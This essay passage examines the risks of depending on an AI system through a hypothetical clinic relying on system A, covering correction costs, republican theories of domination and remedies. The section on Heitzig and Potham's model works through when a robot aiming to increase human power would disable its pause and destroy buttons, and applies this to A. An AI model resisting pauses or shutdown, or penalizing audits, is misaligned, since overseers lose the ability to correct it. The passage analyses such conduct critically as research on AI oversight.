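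An aligned system may also be safer to depend on than many human suppliers. A would tell the manager that the staff were losing their skill if the manager would want to know. A would also help move the clinic's records to B. If the manager understood all this and still preferred to save the cost of training, it would be a little odd to call the result a safety failure.

The comparison with everyday services is fair, but those services have protections besides their suppliers' good intentions. Vaccinated people keep their immunity even if the manufacturer closes. Patients under anaesthetic depend completely on their surgeon, but only for a few hours, and courts can punish a surgeon who abuses that position. Electricity is closer to AI because people need a continuous supply. Regulators usually limit when a power company can cut people off, and hospitals keep backup generators. These examples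 show that people can safely depend on a service with such protections, but not that a supplier's good intentions would be enough without them.

A system can also serve each customer well while customers as a group become more exposed than any of them would like. For example, ten clinics may each count on being able to switch to B, which has room for only two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, as a systemic risk that can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

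### What if the system needs correcting?

Developers can't yet be certain that a system is aligned, and an aligned system may not stay aligned after retraining. Even a perfectly aligned system can break down or come under attack, and its company can go bankrupt or sell it to an owner with other plans. The clinic's loss on a day without A is the same in all these cases, whatever A's goals are.

Dependence also affects which faults people bother to correct. Suppose A develops a fault that costs the clinic f a day. Repairing it means taking A out of service for R days, and without a repair the fault will last for T days. If W is the clinic's withdrawal loss, stopping A for the repair is worthwhile when

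f × T > W × R

If a repair takes 10 days and the fault would otherwise last 100, the clinic should stop A for any fault that causes a daily loss of more than 0.1 at stage 1, 0.4 at stage 2 and 1 at stage 3. At stage 3, the clinic would lose 90 in total by leaving a fault with a daily loss of 0.9 alone, but 100 by stopping A to repair it, so it would do better to leave the fault. Operators may therefore leave a system uncorrected even when it is easy to switch off.

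This argument is weaker for software than for most machines, because engineers can often repair one copy while another keeps running. If the repaired version is ready before the old one stops, R is close to zero and dependence makes correction almost no harder. Correction is still difficult when nobody yet knows how to repair the system, or when the fault makes it too dangerous to keep the system running during the repair.

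The clinic also has to notice the fault, and staff who can no longer read scans can't easily tell when A has missed a tumour. The loss of skill that makes A hard to replace therefore also makes its mistakes harder to find. A second AI system could check A's work, but it might miss the same tumours.

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as a lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's future, with no realistic way to regain it. They note that people could remain alive and prosperous. Anyone who thinks dependence on an aligned system is harmless therefore has to consider both how well the system treats people now and whether they could change course later.

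### An AI system that protects its own usefulness

An AI system's goal of helping people might lead it to resist being stopped. Heitzig and Potham, whose proposed system tries to increase people's power to reach their goals, examine this possibility in a small model with one person and one robot. The person has y bits of power when the robot is running and x bits when it isn't. The robot decides whether to leave a pause button and a destroy button working. It assumes that the person will pause it with probability p at each step and, whenever possible, destroy it with probability q.

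A working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because the person can now choose whether the robot runs. But while the robot is paused, the person loses the y − x bits that came from its help. When x and y are both large, the robot leaves the pause button working only if

p × γ × (y − x) < 1

where γ is the robot's discount factor. The product p × γ is the share of the future that the robot expects to spend paused, with later steps counting for less. The condition therefore compares 1 bit gained all the time with y − x bits lost for part of it.

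If the person has 100 bits with help and 90 without, and γ is 0.99, the approximation gives a cut-off for p of about 1 in 10, and Heitzig and Potham's more exact calculation gives about 1 in 11. A robot that expected to be paused more often than that would disable the button.

The robot is much less willing to leave the destroy button working, because destruction removes its help for good. With the same numbers and p at 5%, it would leave the button working only if the chance of destruction at each step were below about 1 in 1,000. According to Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10, for most settings the robot disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working, unless p, q or the value of its help is too large.

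#### Why reliance makes the robot less willing

The robot becomes less willing to be paused if its help improves, which raises y, or if people lose the ability to manage without it, which lowers x. In both cases a pause takes more power away from people, so a robot that cares about their power has more reason to prevent one, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

The exact cut-off depends on a formula that seems to be inconsistent within the paper. The proof scores a state with power y as −y^α, where α is a negative number set by the designer, but the objective that Heitzig and Potham derive earlier implies −2^(αy). With the second formula and α at −1, the condition becomes

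p × γ × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

If the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, the cut-off falls from about 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. This large drop makes sense because the 10-bit difference means the person can reach 1,024 times as many goals with help.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier version of the work, fits the second formula if its figures count goals instead of bits. In that version, when p and q are both 1% and power with help is 100, the robot disables both buttons only if power without help is about 1 or less. The second formula gives a threshold of 0.98.

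The second formula is also easy to apply to the clinic. Suppose again that the clinic's eleven possible goals are to get a value of at least 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals the clinic can reach with A | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Goals it can reach without A | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| A leaves the pause button working if p × γ is below | 10 | 1.75 | 0.1 |

Since p × γ can't exceed 1, A would accept any number of pauses at stages 1 and 2. At stage 3 it would disable the button if it expected to spend more than a tenth of its time paused. If the clinic paused A one day in five for inspections, A would allow the pauses at stage 2 but disable the button at stage 3, although its objective hadn't changed.

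The problem can get worse once A disables the pause button. While the button works, A has some reason to maintain the clinic's fallback, because the clinic will need it during pauses. Without pauses, the fallback no longer affects A's score, so A has no reason to help the staff stay in practice. Regular pauses therefore have a similar effect to the failure hedge, in which the system plans as if it might stop working.

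#### How much the model supports

The model has only one person, who presses the buttons at fixed rates whether or not anything is wrong, whereas real operators mostly stop a system because they suspect a fault. The robot doesn't count preventing mistakes as a benefit of a pause, and doesn't treat a pause as evidence that it has made a mistake. A robot that did either would probably be more willing to accept pauses. The model also lets the robot disable its own buttons, which a sensible designer would try to make impossible.

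So the proposition doesn't predict what current AI systems will do, but it is a good counterexample to the idea that a system designed to benefit people will always let them stop it. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such refusals would be undesirable, since the system would refuse only when doing so increases human power as it measures it. But that measure or the system's model of the world might be wrong, which is largely why people need a pause button. Heitzig and Potham expect their own measures to miss some important aspects of power.

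### Living at another's discretion

Some philosophers in the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome, object to this kind of dependence even if nothing ever goes wrong. They think freedom means not having a master, so a slave is unfree even if the master is kind.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing, penalizing or misrepresenting an option, or credibly threatening to do so. Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to. The worker speaks with the employer's permission and is therefore not free in the republican sense.

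At stage 3, A could heavily penalize each audit by refusing to read scans afterward. If nobody could prevent this, the clinic would be auditing A by A's permission, even if A welcomed the audits. Pettit is concerned with the domination of individuals, so the patients and staff would be the ones wronged.

Republicans don't object to every kind of dependence. Pettit prefers the word "independency" to "independence" because the second suggests self-sufficiency. Someone may badly need a hospital and still be free if the hospital can't turn them away at will. Pettit doesn't ask for absolute security either. People need enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a trivial penalty may not threaten that. At stage 1, the clinic would lose only 1 a day if A refused.

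Frank Lovett, another republican, included people's alternatives in his early definition of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that, for Lovett, a worker who can easily find an equally good job probably doesn't depend on their current one enough for the employer to dominate them. This is close to Emerson's idea of dependence. *A non-normative theory of power and domination* makes a similar connection. It uses social exchange theory, which studies power in what people provide for one another, to define domination as an extreme inequality of power.

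#### Does kindness help?

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's view to a superintelligent system that cares about people. Sparrow argues that people would not be free, because they would survive at the system's discretion: "The pets of kind owners are still pets." They could not overthrow a superintelligence the way citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that stops listening to them. In Sparrow's view, a guarantee that the system would never want to harm people doesn't solve this, because the system could still harm them if it wanted to.

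*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) replies that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that a perfectly good God doesn't exist. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by its technology, plans to attack alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. A friendly AI system that can overrule humanity stops the attack, while one that can never act against human interests does not. The first system seems better, so Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone intervening for the right reasons. Parents are a more ordinary example, since they have a great deal of power over their children and arguably should.

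The examples make a good case that avoiding domination isn't always the most important thing. But the conclusion applies only to a dominator that intervenes when it should and otherwise leaves people alone, and Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI system would do that. Unlike a child's dependence, people's dependence on AI might also never end.

Alignment is hard to place in this debate because it is partly a fact about a system's character and partly something that people control. Republican theorists don't count a master's good character as protection, since the master could change. An aligned system that nobody could inspect or retrain would likewise offer only its good character. But if the public could inspect the system's aims and have its developers change them, the system would also be under outside control.

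#### Can a machine dominate anyone?

On the usual republican view, only agents can dominate, so bad weather can ruin a farmer but can't dominate one. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated systems have no will or intentions and so can't dominate anyone either. They propose replacing some officials' decisions with automated ones to make people freer. With a speed camera, for example, a driver doesn't have to flatter an officer or risk a fine because the officer is in a bad mood.

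Sparks and Jayaram accept that people can dominate others through a machine. If a bank's algorithm decides who gets a loan and customers can't contest its decisions, the algorithm may just carry out the bankers' wishes. For public decisions, they suggest that automation avoids this problem if the people's representatives introduce it, citizens can contest the results, and the system uses only factors that everyone could accept.

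Their argument works best for systems that apply fixed rules. The more an AI system plans and acts on aims of its own, the harder it is to say that it has no will. Even if the system isn't an agent, the company that runs it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article describes warehouses where algorithms set workloads and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them, usually with no way to object. It may matter little to these workers whether the master is the algorithm or the company.

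A well-controlled service may therefore dominate nobody, even if people can't do without it. In *Digital Domination* (2025), freedom similarly requires ways for people to hold more powerful parties accountable. If A's operator had a legal duty to serve the clinic that a court could enforce quickly, the operator could no longer refuse at will, although the clinic's withdrawal loss would still be 10.

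Pettit adds that an agent dominates only if it knows about its power to interfere. So if A didn't know that the clinic had lost its other options, A would not dominate the clinic, though A's operator might. In Emerson's theory, A's power doesn't depend on what A knows.

The republican argument is also stronger for some uses of AI than others. Pettit considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs, so someone who depends on AI to touch up holiday photographs has little ground for objection. But Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, argues that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, and that even systems that look harmless can therefore dominate citizens.

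Whether this is a safety problem depends partly on how "safety" is defined. A researcher who uses the word to mean avoiding physical harm or loss of control could accept Pettit's view and still treat dependence as a political problem. The political and safety concerns overlap in practice, because a clinic that can stop using A or overrule it is both freer and better able to correct A's mistakes.

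### What would the remedies cost?

Suppose A reads all the clinic's scans. The staff keep their skill if they read scans at least once every 100 days, and B stays in business if the clinic sends it a tenth of the work. If the clinic did neither, it would have no fallback. The table leaves out wages. Its last row assumes the clinic could pay 20 once to convert its records into a format B can read.

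| Remedy | Cost | Fallback without it | Fallback with it | Days without A before it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work without A one day in 100 | 15 a year | 0 | 6 | 2.4 a year |
| B reads a tenth of the scans | 37 a year | 0 | 9 | 4.1 a year |
| Convert old records for B | 20 once | 7 | 9 | 10 in total |

The remedies partly replace one another. If the staff can already read 60 scans a day, keeping B raises the fallback only from 6 to 9 and pays for itself only if A is unavailable for more than 12 days a year. A clinic that cared only about lost service would probably spend too much if it bought every remedy.

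The results also depend on how much practice people need. If the staff had to work without A one day in ten, the loss would be 146 a year, and practice would make up for it only if A were unavailable for more than 24 days a year. Evidence on how quickly doctors lose skills is still mixed, so a clinic would have to find out how much practice its own staff need.

Tests without A are a good first step because they give the staff practice and show whether the fallback works. They need not put patients at risk, since A can read the same scans afterwards and catch anything the staff missed. But a test has to cover the whole job. If A read the 40 scans that the staff had no time for, the clinic would not learn how it would handle them without A.

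A second supplier is less useful if it uses the same cloud provider as A or makes the same mistakes. Portable records are often cheap, but they don't help much unless another supplier can use them. Moving medical records also creates privacy risks.

Some dependence will remain however much people spend on reducing it. If A could detect tumours that no human can see, training the staff would never fully replace it. The clinic would have to rely on other AI systems and on rules about how A's operator may behave. A duty to serve protects the clinic from a deliberate refusal, but it can't keep A running during a power cut.

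### When is dependence acceptable?

People who judge dependence by its results should accept it when the benefit of having the system outweighs the expected loss from times when it is unavailable. They can accept having no alternatives at all if the service is valuable and reliable enough. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a similar answer, unless the designer adds the failure hedge.

Someone more worried about correction would also ask whether people could survive a stoppage long enough to recover. Suppose the clinic would have to close after 30 days without scans, but its staff would need 90 days to relearn how to read them. Its dependence would then be dangerous even if A were very unlikely to fail. The staff could solve this by keeping enough skill for the clinic to stay open for 90 days, even if the withdrawal loss remained high.

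Republicans hold that the supplier must not be free to refuse or punish at will, however well it behaves. Either an enforceable duty to serve or a good alternative could be enough on its own. Luck would make some exceptions for a dominator that could be trusted to use its power rightly, but people would need good evidence that it could be trusted.

These views disagree most about a clinic at stage 3 whose supplier is kind, reliable and answerable to nobody. Someone who judges only by results might consider the arrangement good. A republican would reject it even if A never missed a day. Someone concerned with correction would want to see the staff read a day's scans themselves before accepting it.
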